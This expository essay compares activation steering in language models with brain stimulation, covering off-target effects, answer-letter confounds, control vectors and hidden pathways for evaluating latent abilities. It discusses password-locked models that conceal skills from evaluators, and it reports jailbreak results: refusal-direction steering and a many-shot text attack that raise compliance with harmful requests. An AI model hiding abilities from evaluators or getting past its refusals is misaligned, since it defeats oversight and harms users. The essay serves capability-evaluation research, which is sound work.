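A steering vector changes every feature whose direction it overlaps with. The size of the change depends on the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the vector for decoding ciphers has a cosine of 0.3 with a direction that makes answers longer, steering at a strength of 5 also moves the activations by 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 along that direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, so the change would be only about 0.08.

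Larger overlaps are likely in vectors calculated from contrasting prompts, because the prompts rarely differ in only one respect. Lowering α does not help much, because it shrinks the intended and unintended changes in roughly the same proportion.

Different vectors can also produce the same behavior, as Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*. For small changes, the effect of a vector v on the model's output is roughly

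change in output ≈ αJv

where J is a table of numbers, called the Jacobian, that gives the sensitivity of each output to each number in the residual stream. If some direction v₀ has no effect on the output, so that Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

The toy model from the first section shows how different the two vectors can be. Its one unit multiplies the three numbers in the stream by 0.5, 1 and 1 and adds the results. The vector v = (0.6, 0, 0.8) adds 0.3 + 0 + 0.8 = 1.1 to the total. The direction v₀ = (0, 1, −1) adds nothing, because the last two terms cancel. So v + v₀ = (0.6, 1, −0.2) also adds 1.1, although it is almost perpendicular to v (the cosine between them is 0.17). Someone who saw only the unit's output could not tell which vector the experimenter had used.

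A real model has tens of thousands of outputs, and its Jacobian changes with the prompt, so a direction that has no effect on one prompt may change the output on another. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the idea on two models and five traits, such as formality and politeness. They added random perpendicular directions to each steering vector and had classifiers score the text for the trait. On average, the scores differed by only about 0.12 standard deviations in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen.

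This test is weaker than it looks, because v plus a perpendicular direction still contains all of v. When vectors obtained by two different methods were also compared, the two for sentiment were about 123 degrees apart but gave similar scores. Similar scores could mean that the vectors work equally well or that neither does much, and comparing the scores only with each other can't distinguish these explanations.

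The perpendicular directions did change the model's logits, its raw output scores. When Venkatesh and Kurapath steered Qwen toward formality, the logits for the next token moved a distance of 43.7 from their unsteered values. Adding a perpendicular direction of the same length moved them another 40.9. For truthfulness, the steering vector moved them 113.1 and the perpendicular direction 118.2.

The paper emphasizes that adding a perpendicular vector changed the output less than replacing the vector with a random one, with ratios of 0.47 to 0.73. But if the model were equally sensitive to all directions, the ratio would be about 0.71 (1/√2), because the replacement changes the stream more. Qwen's ratios were all between 0.67 and 0.73. The additions therefore changed the output substantially, in ways that the trait classifiers mostly missed.

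The broader conclusion still has support from the password-locked models, where two nearly perpendicular kinds of vector restored the same hidden ability.

### When the vector moves the answer letter

Many evaluations ask a model to choose a lettered answer, and a vector can affect which letter it chooses without affecting the judgment behind the choice. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, devised a test to separate these effects. The test keeps the stimulation the same and changes the available choices, as Valenstein's group did when they took away the food.

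They used questions about whether a behavior in a particular setting is taboo, normal or expected. To calculate the vectors, they always had A mean taboo, B normal and C expected, and recorded the activations just before the answer. They then subtracted the average activations for one label from the average for another. Keeping the vector, layer and strength fixed, they asked new questions with the letters reassigned. When A means expected, for example, the vector should favor A if it pushes the model's judgment toward "expected", but C if it pushes the model toward the old letter.

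The table gives the average effect in four models, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. Each figure is a change in the log odds of the target answer against the contrasting answer, so a change of 4.63 multiplies the odds by about 100.

| Meanings of A, B and C | Push toward the original letter | Push toward the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
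| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

With the original letters, the vectors look extremely effective, and the problem isn't visible in that row. The second and third rows are the clearest test because every meaning has a new letter. In those rows, the push toward the intended meaning became slightly negative, while most of the push toward the original letter remained. In the last three rows, one meaning keeps its letter, which may explain some of the positive push toward the intended meaning.

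Gao and colleagues also changed the order of the rows and replaced A, B and C with X, Y and Z or with 1, 2 and 3. The effect followed the symbol's place in its series (C, Z or 3) more than the answer's row, although it was weaker with the new symbols. The pattern persisted on questions the models answered correctly under all six assignments without steering, so they had not simply misunderstood the reassigned letters.

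The vectors probably included the letters because the prompt already contained them when the experimenters recorded the activations. Vectors calculated from activations before the list of answers had almost no effect on the letters. A component with 15 percent of the original vectors' squared length produced 96 percent of their effect on the letters. Removing that component did not make the remainder any better at changing the judgment.

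The result varied by model and task. When Gao and colleagues varied letters, symbols and row order together, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letter, unlike the other three models. On another set of moral questions, the average effect also followed the meaning. But those experiments steered in the middle layers, while the letter effect in the first dataset was strong mainly in later layers, so the choice of layer might explain part of the difference.

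A constant push toward one letter can raise some scores but not others. If 200 questions have four options each and the correct answers are evenly spread, a model that always chooses C gets 50 right, which is the average for random guessing. The risk of mistaking the push for the target behavior is greatest when a letter always has the same meaning, as in a test where A is always "yes" or always the harmful choice.

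Steering can also affect free text differently from multiple-choice answers. Gao and colleagues tested published steering vectors on two Llama 2 chat models. The refusal vector made the models choose refusing answers much more often, but they did not refuse more when they wrote their own replies. The vector for sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, did not increase sycophantic choices on multiple choice but did make the written replies more sycophantic.

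### What a random vector can rule out

A norm-matched control tests whether the direction of a steering vector matters or whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect. Experimenters usually draw a random number for each dimension, rescale the vector to the length of the steering vector, and add it at the same layer, positions and strength. If the steering vector induces the behavior and random vectors don't, the size of the disturbance alone can't explain the result.

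One random vector is not enough as a control, because some random vectors will do better than others by luck. If the steering vector were no different from the random ones, it would still outperform all the controls one time in six with five controls, one time in 20 with 19, and one time in 100 with 99.

Comparing a stimulation vector with random vectors, even a hundred of them, can't rule out that it overlaps with a correlated feature. Random directions barely overlap with any particular feature, so they would not have reproduced the push toward the letter C. Gao and colleagues had already subtracted the effect of random vectors, but the letter effect remained, and detecting it required changing the test questions.

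Random vectors also tend to point in directions the model hardly uses. In Llama, Venkatesh and Kurapath found that activations on 200 prompts varied appreciably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions, though the true number may be higher because a sample of 200 can't reveal many more than that. On average, a random vector would have only about 1.5 percent of its squared length in those 60 directions. A stricter comparison uses random vectors that vary in the same proportions as the model's natural activations, to test whether any push along commonly used directions would work. Gao and colleagues used ten such vectors, and the small component that moved the letters had a larger effect than these vectors did.

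Reversing the steering vector is another useful control, because it keeps the vector's length but pushes the activations in the opposite direction. If v and −v both raise the score, the effect can't come from having more of whatever v is supposed to represent. A vector for an unrelated concept, calculated in the same way from other prompts, helps to check whether the effect comes from how the vector was made.

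Suppose that random vectors raise the cipher model's score from 10 to an average of 60 out of 200, while the steering vector raises it to 140. The steering vector's direction then accounts for only 80 of its 130 extra correct answers. The other 50 are still evidence of what the model can do, because a random vector contains no information about ciphers. If the model correctly decodes new sentences under random disturbance, the ability to decode them must come almost entirely from the model and its prompt. Perhaps the model had a tendency not to try, which almost any disturbance could disrupt.

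The conclusion is different when the behavior is simple. If random vectors make a model answer "yes" or stop refusing, the disturbance may only have broken something, and the change provides little evidence about a latent skill. In the Qwen experiment from the first section, most comparison directions also worked, so the experimenters could not attribute the result to the intended direction. This did not settle whether the model had the ability.

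### Damage that hides an ability

Off-target effects usually make a model worse at something, and stronger steering makes this harder to avoid. Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that the linear approximation leaves an error that grows with the square of the steering strength, α, when α is small. Doubling α then doubles the planned change but roughly quadruples the error. The error isn't always harmful, but at high strengths it can outweigh the intended change.

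In the previous section, grafting helped one password-locked model choose the right letters but often left its written answers incoherent. The model still had the knowledge, but an evaluator who read only the written answers would have seen much less of it.

Small error rates add up over long answers. Suppose steering activates a complete decoding routine but gives each token a 5 percent chance of being wrong, and one wrong token ruins a sentence. The model would then get a 12-token sentence right about 54 percent of the time (0.95¹²). In a 2,048-token chain of reasoning, even a 0.1 percent error rate would leave only a 13 percent chance of avoiding every error. Models can sometimes correct their mistakes, so the real failure rate may be lower, but failing a long task under steering is still weaker evidence of inability than failing a short one.

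Neuroscientists have the same difficulty, because disturbing one brain area can temporarily impair distant areas that an ability needs. Stimulation can also bring out a competing behavior. Urstadt and Berridge's rats ate most readily when the stimulation was new, so testing them only after many sessions would have shown a weaker effect on eating.

Evaluators can measure the damage by testing the steered model on tasks that need similar skills and that it does well without steering. For the cipher model, they could ask it to copy out ordinary sentences of the same length. If it normally copies 195 of 200 correctly but manages only 40 with the vector, a low decoding score at that strength shows almost nothing about whether it can decode. The evaluators should try weaker vectors, fewer layers or fewer token positions until copying recovers, and then test decoding again. If copying stays near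 195 and the model still fails to decode, damage is a much less plausible explanation, though the evaluators may still have chosen the wrong direction.

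## Does stimulation create states the system never reaches by itself?

Even a stimulation that affects only its target can mislead an experimenter if it produces a pattern of activity that never occurs naturally. The resulting behavior might show how the system reacts to strange internal states, but very little about what it can do in its ordinary ones. Neuroscientists describe this problem geometrically, and language model researchers now describe it in much the same way.

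### The patterns a brain uses

The activity of 100 neurons at any moment can be described by 100 firing rates, or one point in a 100-dimensional space. Neurons share inputs and excite or inhibit each other, so their rates rise and fall together, and the patterns that occur without stimulation fill only a small part of that space. *Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) calls this part the intrinsic manifold. For example, if two neurons always fire at the same rate without stimulation, all their natural patterns lie on a diagonal line, and a current that excites only one of them pushes the pattern off that line.

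They compare the experimenter to a Martian who studies a clock by moving its atoms. Moving a cogwheel's atoms one at a time tears it apart, but moving them all together turns it and shows what it drives. Stimulation should likewise put a group of neurons into a pattern of activity they could have reached by themselves. No stimulation can do this for the whole brain, because a pattern that is normal for the stimulated neurons won't match what the other neurons are doing. Whether a state counts as natural therefore depends on which neurons the experimenter considers.

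Negative results are especially hard to interpret. If experimenters produce a natural pattern and the behavior stays the same, those neurons may be irrelevant, or the behavior may need other neurons as well. If the pattern was unnatural, it is also possible that the neurons control the behavior but the experimenters drove them in the wrong way. Jazayeri and Afraz rank negative results from unnatural patterns among the least informative, so a crude stimulation that fails to bring out an ability is poor evidence that the animal lacks it.

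Unnatural stimulation can still be informative when it has a specific effect. Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see phosphenes, spots of light that look unfamiliar, so the current evidently doesn't reproduce normal vision. Yet strong enough stimulation of the same area makes an animal turn toward something. Orienting must depend on only some features of the activity in this area, and the current reproduces those features.

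In another experiment, researchers stimulated the retina with light on a scale close to the width of a single cone, one of the cells that respond to color. This is finer than anything the eye sees naturally. People reported many colors, including some they had never seen before. Their visual systems could produce these experiences, but Jazayeri and Afraz point out that someone who began studying color vision this way might have missed its main principle, that it relies on three types of cone.

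### Patterns that monkeys could not learn to produce

An animal might be able to reach unusual patterns of neural activity by itself if it had a reason to. Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested this in *Neural constraints on learning* with a brain–computer interface that moved a cursor on a screen according to activity in a monkey's motor cortex. They recorded 85 to 91 units, each representing the activity at one electrode, but about ten dimensions captured most of the ways the units varied together.

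Each session began with a mapping from activity to cursor movement that the monkey could use easily. The researchers then changed the mapping, without stimulating the brain. After some changes, the monkey could regain control by using its usual patterns to move the cursor in new directions, but other changes required patterns outside the ten dimensions.

Two monkeys completed 42 sessions in which their usual patterns were enough to regain control and 54 that required new patterns. They recovered much more of their control when the usual patterns were enough. When the original mapping returned after those sessions, they briefly performed worse, a sign that they had learned something. This did not happen after the sessions that required new patterns. Both kinds of mapping disrupted performance equally at first and required similar changes in the individual units, so the difference was not simply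 due to the new patterns being a bigger change.

Some patterns are therefore hard for an animal to produce within a few hours, even when they would help it succeed. If experimenters forced such a pattern with an electrode and a new behavior appeared, the animal probably could not have produced that behavior by itself that day. Sadtler and colleagues suggest that practice over several days might help, and that the animal's natural patterns might have to change. The manifold is therefore a better guide to what an animal can do now than to what it could learn.

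### Matching natural activity

Kim, Adhikari and Deisseroth (2017), in *Integration of optogenetics with complementary methodologies in systems neuroscience*, are more optimistic about avoiding unnatural states. They write that experimenters can tune optogenetics to match natural activity in timing, strength or pattern across individual cells. Some light-sensitive channels let neurons follow up to 200 pulses per second. Others make cells more excitable for many minutes without forcing them to fire, so the cells' normal inputs still determine when they fire. Experimenters can also restrict the channels to cells that were active during a particular behavior, as in the memory experiments.

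Whether stimulation produces a behavior can depend on how precisely it targets cells. In one experiment that Kim and colleagues describe, electrical stimulation of part of the hypothalamus failed to make mice attack, probably because it also activated nearby cells and fibers involved in other behaviors, such as defense. When the researchers used light to activate only the cells they were targeting, the mice attacked intruders.

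However, stimulation can match one aspect of natural activity without matching the others. In the memory experiments, for instance, the light reached cells that had been active during learning but did not reproduce the order in which they normally fire. Experimenters also need a recording of the natural pattern to match it. Female flies court only when certain neurons are strongly activated, and nobody has recorded a female courting without stimulation. Matching therefore works best for testing whether a known pattern causes a known behavior, rather than for finding an ability that an animal has never shown.

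### States that no prompt produces

In a language model, the natural states are the activations that prompts produce. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that steering almost surely puts a model into a state that no prompt produces. ("Surjective" would mean that every steered state had some prompt leading to it.)

A prompt is a sequence of tokens with a maximum length, so the number of possible prompts is enormous but finite. At a given layer and token position, each prompt leads to one point in activation space. The space has infinitely many points, so prompts reach almost none of them. Adding a vector moves the activation from a prompt's point to another point, which is extremely unlikely to be one that another prompt reaches. The proof covers random vectors and vectors calculated as a difference of averages. Someone could build a vector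 to reach another prompt's point at one token, but the match would then almost surely fail at the next token. "Almost surely" means that exceptions are conceivable but have probability zero, given that training starts from random weights.

The theorem concerns only exact matches. It applies even to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would have no noticeable effect on the model's writing, so the theorem doesn't distinguish small changes to activations from large ones. Mishra and colleagues leave near matches to future work. The proof also assumes that activations are exact real numbers, whereas computers round them.

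Their experiments give some idea of how far steered activations are from those that prompts produce. They used a method that reconstructs a prompt from its activations one token at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one that matches. On three small models, this recovered the prompts behind ordinary activations. With steered activations it failed at the first token, because even the closest candidate's activations were far from the steered ones. That candidate was usually the token in the original prompt, so the steered states still resembled the states they came from more than those of any other prompt the method tried. The search considered only prompts of the same length, so it could have missed a longer prompt that came closer.

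### The same behavior from a different state

The proof does not rule out a prompt that produces the same *behavior*, although a caption in the paper says there is none. It builds on an earlier result that two different prompts almost surely never produce identical activations. "What is 2 + 2?" and "Please add 2 and 2" therefore put a model into different states, but it answers 4 to both. Every new prompt puts a model into a state it has never been in before, so reaching a new state is not unusual in itself.

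In one experiment, Mishra and colleagues got similar behavior from very different states. They filled a model's prompt with up to 64 examples of harmful requests receiving helpful answers, then made a new harmful request. With many examples, the model often complied, much as it did when they removed its refusal direction by steering. But its activations moved further from those produced by steering as they added examples.

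They also compared steering with a simple text-only attack. For four of their seven models, the table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model complied with.

| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 48 | 77 | 100 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4 | 93 | 99 |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | 0 | 0 | 91 |

Mishra and colleagues conclude that successful steering does not imply a weakness that users could exploit with prompts. The last row supports this, although other text attacks might succeed where this one failed. But in the other six models both attacks raised compliance, so steering was still a useful warning. An evaluator who sees a behavior under steering has good reason to look harder for a prompt that produces it, but may not find one.

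Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, explain why prompts and steering might often have similar effects. They treat a model as if it had a degree of belief in a concept, such as a personality it should answer with. Examples in the prompt add evidence for the concept, and steering changes how strongly the model believed in it to begin with. The two effects add up:

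log odds = am + b + γN¹⁻ᵅ

The log odds are the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of answering in line with the concept. Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log odds with no steering and no examples. The constants a, γ and α are fitted to data, and α makes each further example count for less.

Suppose a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, so that the last term is the square root of N. With no steering and no examples, the log odds are −6, and the model shows the behavior about 0.25 percent of the time. Without steering, it takes 36 examples to reach even odds, because the square root of 36 is 6, which cancels the −6. At a steering strength of 1 it takes 16 examples, at 2 it takes 4, and at 3 it takes none.

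Bigelow and colleagues tested the equation mainly on Llama-3.1-8B, with yes-or-no questions about whether the model would say certain things. Prompts contained up to 128 examples from a personality such as a psychopath or a narcissist. The predicted probabilities correlated at 0.98 with the measured ones for steering strengths left out of the fitting. The equation also predicted how many examples would tip the model toward the new personality, with a correlation of 0.97.

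If the equation holds, an evaluator who finds a behavior by steering can estimate how many examples would produce it without steering, and then try that many. This is compatible with the theorem because the examples and the vector can produce the same answers through different activations.

The equation has not been tested on tasks such as decoding a cipher, where evaluators would most like to use it. Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviors that a capable model could learn to follow from examples, and most of their tests involved saying yes or no. Decoding a cipher requires a computation as well as a willingness to attempt it, so examples might never match what a vector achieves. The equation also stopped working at high steering strengths, and the researchers suggest that this happened because the activations had left the region in which the model represents the concept linearly.

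### A decision flipped by a silent unit

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, constructed a tiny network in which steering gets the right answer by an unnatural route. The network receives four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and has three units. Each unit calculates a weighted sum and outputs it if it is positive, or zero if it is not, a rule called ReLU:

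- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network adds the three outputs and answers A if the total is above zero and B otherwise. Each class has only two natural states. The average A state is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) and the average B state is (0, 0, 1, 0.5), so the steering vector from B to A is v = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| State | Four numbers | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
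|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B plus v | 0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B plus v | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The vector changes both B states into A, as the experimenter intended. For the first B state, it works through unit 3, which no natural state activates. Grant and colleagues call a unit, direction or circuit a hidden pathway if it is inactive in natural states but affects behavior under an intervention. For the second B state, the vector works through unit 1, which a natural A state also uses. Someone who saw only the answers could not tell the two cases apart.

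As a check, they move the steered state to the nearest mixture of natural A states. The answer returns to B, and they conclude that the vector had worked only because it pushed the state outside the natural range. But the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A states, and the network's total for that average is zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A. The check also cancels the change in the second B state, even though that change had used a natural unit. An average of natural states can therefore be unnatural itself, which matters because experimenters calculate many steering vectors from averages.

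### Harmless and harmful departures

Nearly every intervention pushes activations outside their natural range, so that can't be enough to discredit an experiment. Grant and colleagues tested three common kinds, including sparse autoencoders and vectors from differences of averages, and all three shifted the activations away from their natural distribution. Even combining natural values can produce an unnatural state. If the natural states fill a circle of radius 1, taking the first coordinate of (1, 0) and the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle.

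A departure from the states a system reaches by itself is harmless for many purposes if it has no effect on the rest of the network. For instance, it may lie along a direction that the next layer multiplies by zero, or the next layers may depend only on whether a number is positive or negative, so that raising it from 2 to 20 changes nothing. A departure can be harmful if it activates a hidden pathway or sets up a change in behavior that appears only in some other context.

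Grant and colleagues illustrate the second danger by adding a third answer, C, and a number representing the context to the tiny network. For the first B state, the unsteered network answers C only when the context number is above 1.25. Steering lowers this threshold to 0.75 because unit 3 also contributes to C. At a context of 0.5, the steered network gives the intended answer, A. At a context of 1, it answers C, although neither the vector nor that context would have produced C by itself. Experimenters who tested the vector only at 0.5 would have missed this.

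A hidden pathway undermines the claim that the system normally produces an output the way it did under stimulation, but not the claim that someone can drive the system to that output.

Some evidence suggests that interventions are more reliable when they stay closer to natural states. When Grant and colleagues searched for an intervention in a Llama model, they added a penalty for leaving the natural range. A small penalty reduced the departure without lowering accuracy. In artificial tasks, interventions that departed further from natural states tended to work less well on classes left out of the search. Grant and colleagues caution that a smaller departure can still activate a hidden pathway.

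### An argument about an illusion

Hidden pathways can also make an experimenter misidentify where a model stores information. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this for activation patching, in which researchers copy part of a model's activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Their example is a network that outputs whatever number x it receives. It has three hidden units with the values (x, 0, x), and its output is

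0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 1 changes with x but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 would affect the output, but it is always zero without intervention. Only unit 3 passes x to the output. In a run with x = 1, the hidden values are (1, 0, 1). Copying in the coordinate from a run with x = 5, along the direction halfway between units 1 and 2, changes the hidden values to (3, 2, 1) and makes the output 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The copying used the variation in unit 1 to switch on unit 2, but because the output now matches the other run's, it looks as if this direction stores x.

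Researchers found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model read sentences that introduced two people, such as Mary and John, and ended with John giving something to a person the model had to name. The right answer was Mary, the name that appeared only once. The researchers used optimization to find directions that seemed to store the order of the two names, then measured how much patching each direction reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100 percent means that, on average, the model came to prefer the wrong name.

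One direction was inside an MLP, a part of a layer that processes each token position separately. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 percent. Without the part of the direction that could not affect the MLP's output, the reduction was only 13.5 percent. Replacing all the MLP's activations slightly increased the preference, so the model probably did not keep the information in this MLP. Patching a direction in the residual stream reduced the preference by 141 percent, and by 128 percent in the corresponding test.

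Makelov and colleagues conclude that patching the residual stream is less prone to this illusion, which is reassuring because most steering also acts there. However, steering can activate a silent direction more easily than patching can. In the toy network, patching along unit 2 alone does nothing because the copied value is always zero, but a steering vector can add 2 to that unit, which raises the output by 4 for any input.

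In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They note that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 changed the predicted name only 4.2 percent of the time, and they regard this as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several parts of the model contribute to the prediction, so a consistent partial shift from one part can matter.

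Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for the illusion rejects good directions. Their example is unit 3 of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries x. When they removed the part of its direction that doesn't affect the output, the remainder was (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along it raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5. But they left the remainder at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues do, the output is 5 again. Rescaling also gives 5 for the suspicious direction between units 1 and 2, so the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the coordinates of the hidden layer makes the two directions swap roles. They think such a swap is less plausible in a real model, where it would have to combine different components.

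### Does a hidden pathway count as a latent capacity?

If hidden pathways exist in real models, Wu and colleagues would regard them as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. This view has some merit, because the mechanism of a latent capacity may well be inactive in every state that researchers have recorded. If we dismissed a pathway as an artifact merely because it is normally inactive, we would have to dismiss every latent capacity too.

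How much the pathway does matters more. Unit 3 in the tiny network adds a positive number to the total, which is enough to change B into A, but it contains no unused skill. If a vector switched on a silent circuit in the cipher model and the model then correctly decoded new sentences, each with a different key, the circuit would be doing something much more complicated. The female fly's courtship circuit is more like that cipher circuit, because it is silent in natural conditions but organizes a song and responds to smell.

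Because of how networks learn, they are unlikely to contain a complicated circuit that has never been active. Training adjusts each weight according to its effect on the model's answers. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training example, neither the unit nor small changes to its weights affect those answers, so training can't improve it. Stimulating such a unit can still push the output in some direction by accident, but a long series of them is very unlikely to decode ciphers that way. If steering reveals a complicated skill, then probably either the circuit was active at some point in training and later training made it inactive, or the vector combined parts that the model regularly uses for other things. The second possibility resembles the electro-fink, because the complete routine might exist only while the vector is present.

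Whether a pathway looks hidden also depends on the inputs researchers have tried. In the password-locked models, grafting set a coordinate to the value it had with the password. An evaluator who didn't know the password would never have seen that value, and might have dismissed grafting as a push into an unnatural state, even though the state was natural for prompts the evaluator hadn't thought of. A sample of activations can show that a steered state is unusual for that sample, but it can't rule out that some other input would produce something close to it.

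### Steering along natural states

Experimenters can try to steer only through states the model already reaches by itself. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, did this with questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" In Llama-3.1-8B, the average activations for the seven answers form a loop, with the days in order. Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, which cuts across the loop. If the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday would be only 0.22 from the center, far from every day's average. Steering along the loop would instead take the activations past Tuesday and Wednesday.

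They compared the two routes at 50 intermediate points for each pair of answers. Along the loop, the model's most probable answer changed smoothly from one day to the next. Along the straight line, the probability jumped between days that are not neighbors, and partway across, words that were not days sometimes became more probable than any single day. The same happened with months, letters and ages. On average, steering along the curve kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to the model's natural outputs than steering along the straight line did.

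They also worked backward, choosing a natural sequence of outputs and searching for activations that would produce it, without requiring the search to follow the curve in activation space. The activations they found lay closer to that curve than to the straight line. This makes it less likely that the curve merely summarizes the data and has no influence on what the model does.

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) show in *The Shape of Beliefs* that steering in a straight line can have side effects. They showed Llama-3.2-1B random numbers with an average of 300 and a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 100, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the same average and spread. They then steered it toward an average of 500. Steering with a straight vector moved the average but also made the spread much larger, while steering along the curve kept the spread closer to 100.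 An evaluator who checked only the average would have considered both interventions successful.

A large spread can also occur without stimulation. When the average of the series jumped from 300 to 700, the model's predictions became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to settle. Sarfati and colleagues interpret this as uncertainty about what the numbers represent. The straight vector might have put the model into a similar state of uncertainty. That would be an unwanted side effect, but the right prompt could also cause it.

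In both studies, the experimenters moved a model between answers it already gives, so neither shows that steering along natural states can bring out a new ability. Wurgaft and colleagues needed examples of every answer to draw the loop, but an evaluator looking for an unknown ability has no examples of the model using it. The evaluator could partly make up for this by recording the model's activations while it reads correct solutions written by someone else. Those states are natural, even if the model never writes such solutions itself. However, following a solution may require less than producing one, so steering the model close to those states might not be enough to make it solve the problem.

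## How does the rest of the network respond?

When experimenters change the activity of one part of a network, connected parts change too, and the resulting behavior depends on both. In a brain, this response can make an area look essential to a skill that is stored elsewhere. In a language model, it can cancel some or all of a steering vector's effect. Most of the evidence from brains comes from experiments that silence neurons rather than stimulate them, so only some of the findings apply to stimulation.

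### Skills that survive the loss of an area

In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, to get water. Each rat settled on its own precise sequence of paw movements. The researchers then injected muscimol, which suppresses neurons, into the part of the motor cortex that controls the forelimb. All five rats got the interval right much less often, and their movements lost their usual form. On its own, this result suggests that the motor cortex helps produce the skill.

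But the same laboratory had already destroyed a larger part of the motor cortex in other trained rats, and they had kept the skill. One rat that went through both procedures performed badly under muscimol, but ten days after the researchers destroyed its motor cortex, it pressed the lever as well as ever, without practice in between. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, the researchers began this comparison after an injection accidentally damaged a rat's cortex.

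The researchers found the same discrepancy in zebra finches, whose males learn a courtship song. A small area called Nif sends excitatory signals to another area, HVC, which is thought to generate the song's timing. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang their normal song when they resumed singing two days later. The researchers injected muscimol into Nif in five other birds. These birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of young birds just starting to learn. The same dose injected just above Nif, closer to HVC, had no effect, so the drug had probably not leaked into HVC.

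To find out why, Otchy and colleagues recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on one side of the brain. In the four birds that lost more than 80 percent of Nif, HVC's background activity dropped immediately and recovered over several hours. The birds sang again after about 1.3 hours on average, and some of those first songs were badly degraded. Their songs returned to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing returned to its usual pattern by the third. HVC could therefore produce the song without Nif, but not while it was still adjusted to receiving Nif's input.

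A computer simulation gave one explanation of the recovery. It modeled HVC as a chain in which each group of neurons makes the next group fire. Without input from Nif, many neurons no longer reached their firing threshold, so activity moved along the chain more slowly and often stopped early. When each neuron could adjust its threshold to restore its usual firing rate, activity reached the end of the chain again. The real birds' songs had also slowed and broken off early before recovering. Other mechanisms could have the same effect, but the simulation shows that recovery doesn't require practice.

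### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues call an area *permissive* if a behavior depends on its activity in the short term but gets no essential information or computation from it. An *instructive* area contributes information or computation that the rest of the system lacks. Nif seems to be permissive for adult song, and the motor cortex for the rats' lever skill. Young finches do need Nif to learn their song, and rats need the motor cortex to learn the skill. These areas can therefore affect the behavior through real pathways, although the behavior no longer depends on what they supply. Bence Ölveczky, who led the research, told Scientific American that a circuit that can perform a function does not necessarily perform it under normal conditions, which is the difference between the mechanism claim and the use claim.

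Recovery after an area is lost does not prove that the area was permissive, because another area might have taken over. Quintana, Bounds and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits*, used light to separate these explanations in 13 mice trained to detect faint visual patterns:

1. They silenced the primary visual cortex on a third of the trials, and the mice became much worse at detecting the patterns on those trials.
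2. They silenced it throughout each daily session for six days. On the first full day, the mice did about as well as they had without silencing.
3. They went back to silencing it on a third of the trials, and the mice again did badly on those trials.

If the visual cortex had been permissive and a downstream area had readjusted to losing its input, the mice should have coped in the third stage. If that readjustment had worn off between sessions, when the visual cortex was active again, the mice should have started each session of the second stage badly, but they did not. Quintana and colleagues conclude that mice normally rely on the visual cortex for this task but can use other areas when it is continuously unavailable. The recovery may have been incomplete, since a comparison of 13 mice could miss a moderate deficit.

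Two areas can also share a role in ordinary operation. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes how stimulating either the superior colliculus or the frontal eye field makes a monkey's eyes jump. Removing either area disrupts these movements only temporarily, but removing both causes a lasting deficit. Someone who removed only one area and waited could wrongly conclude that it had never contributed to them.

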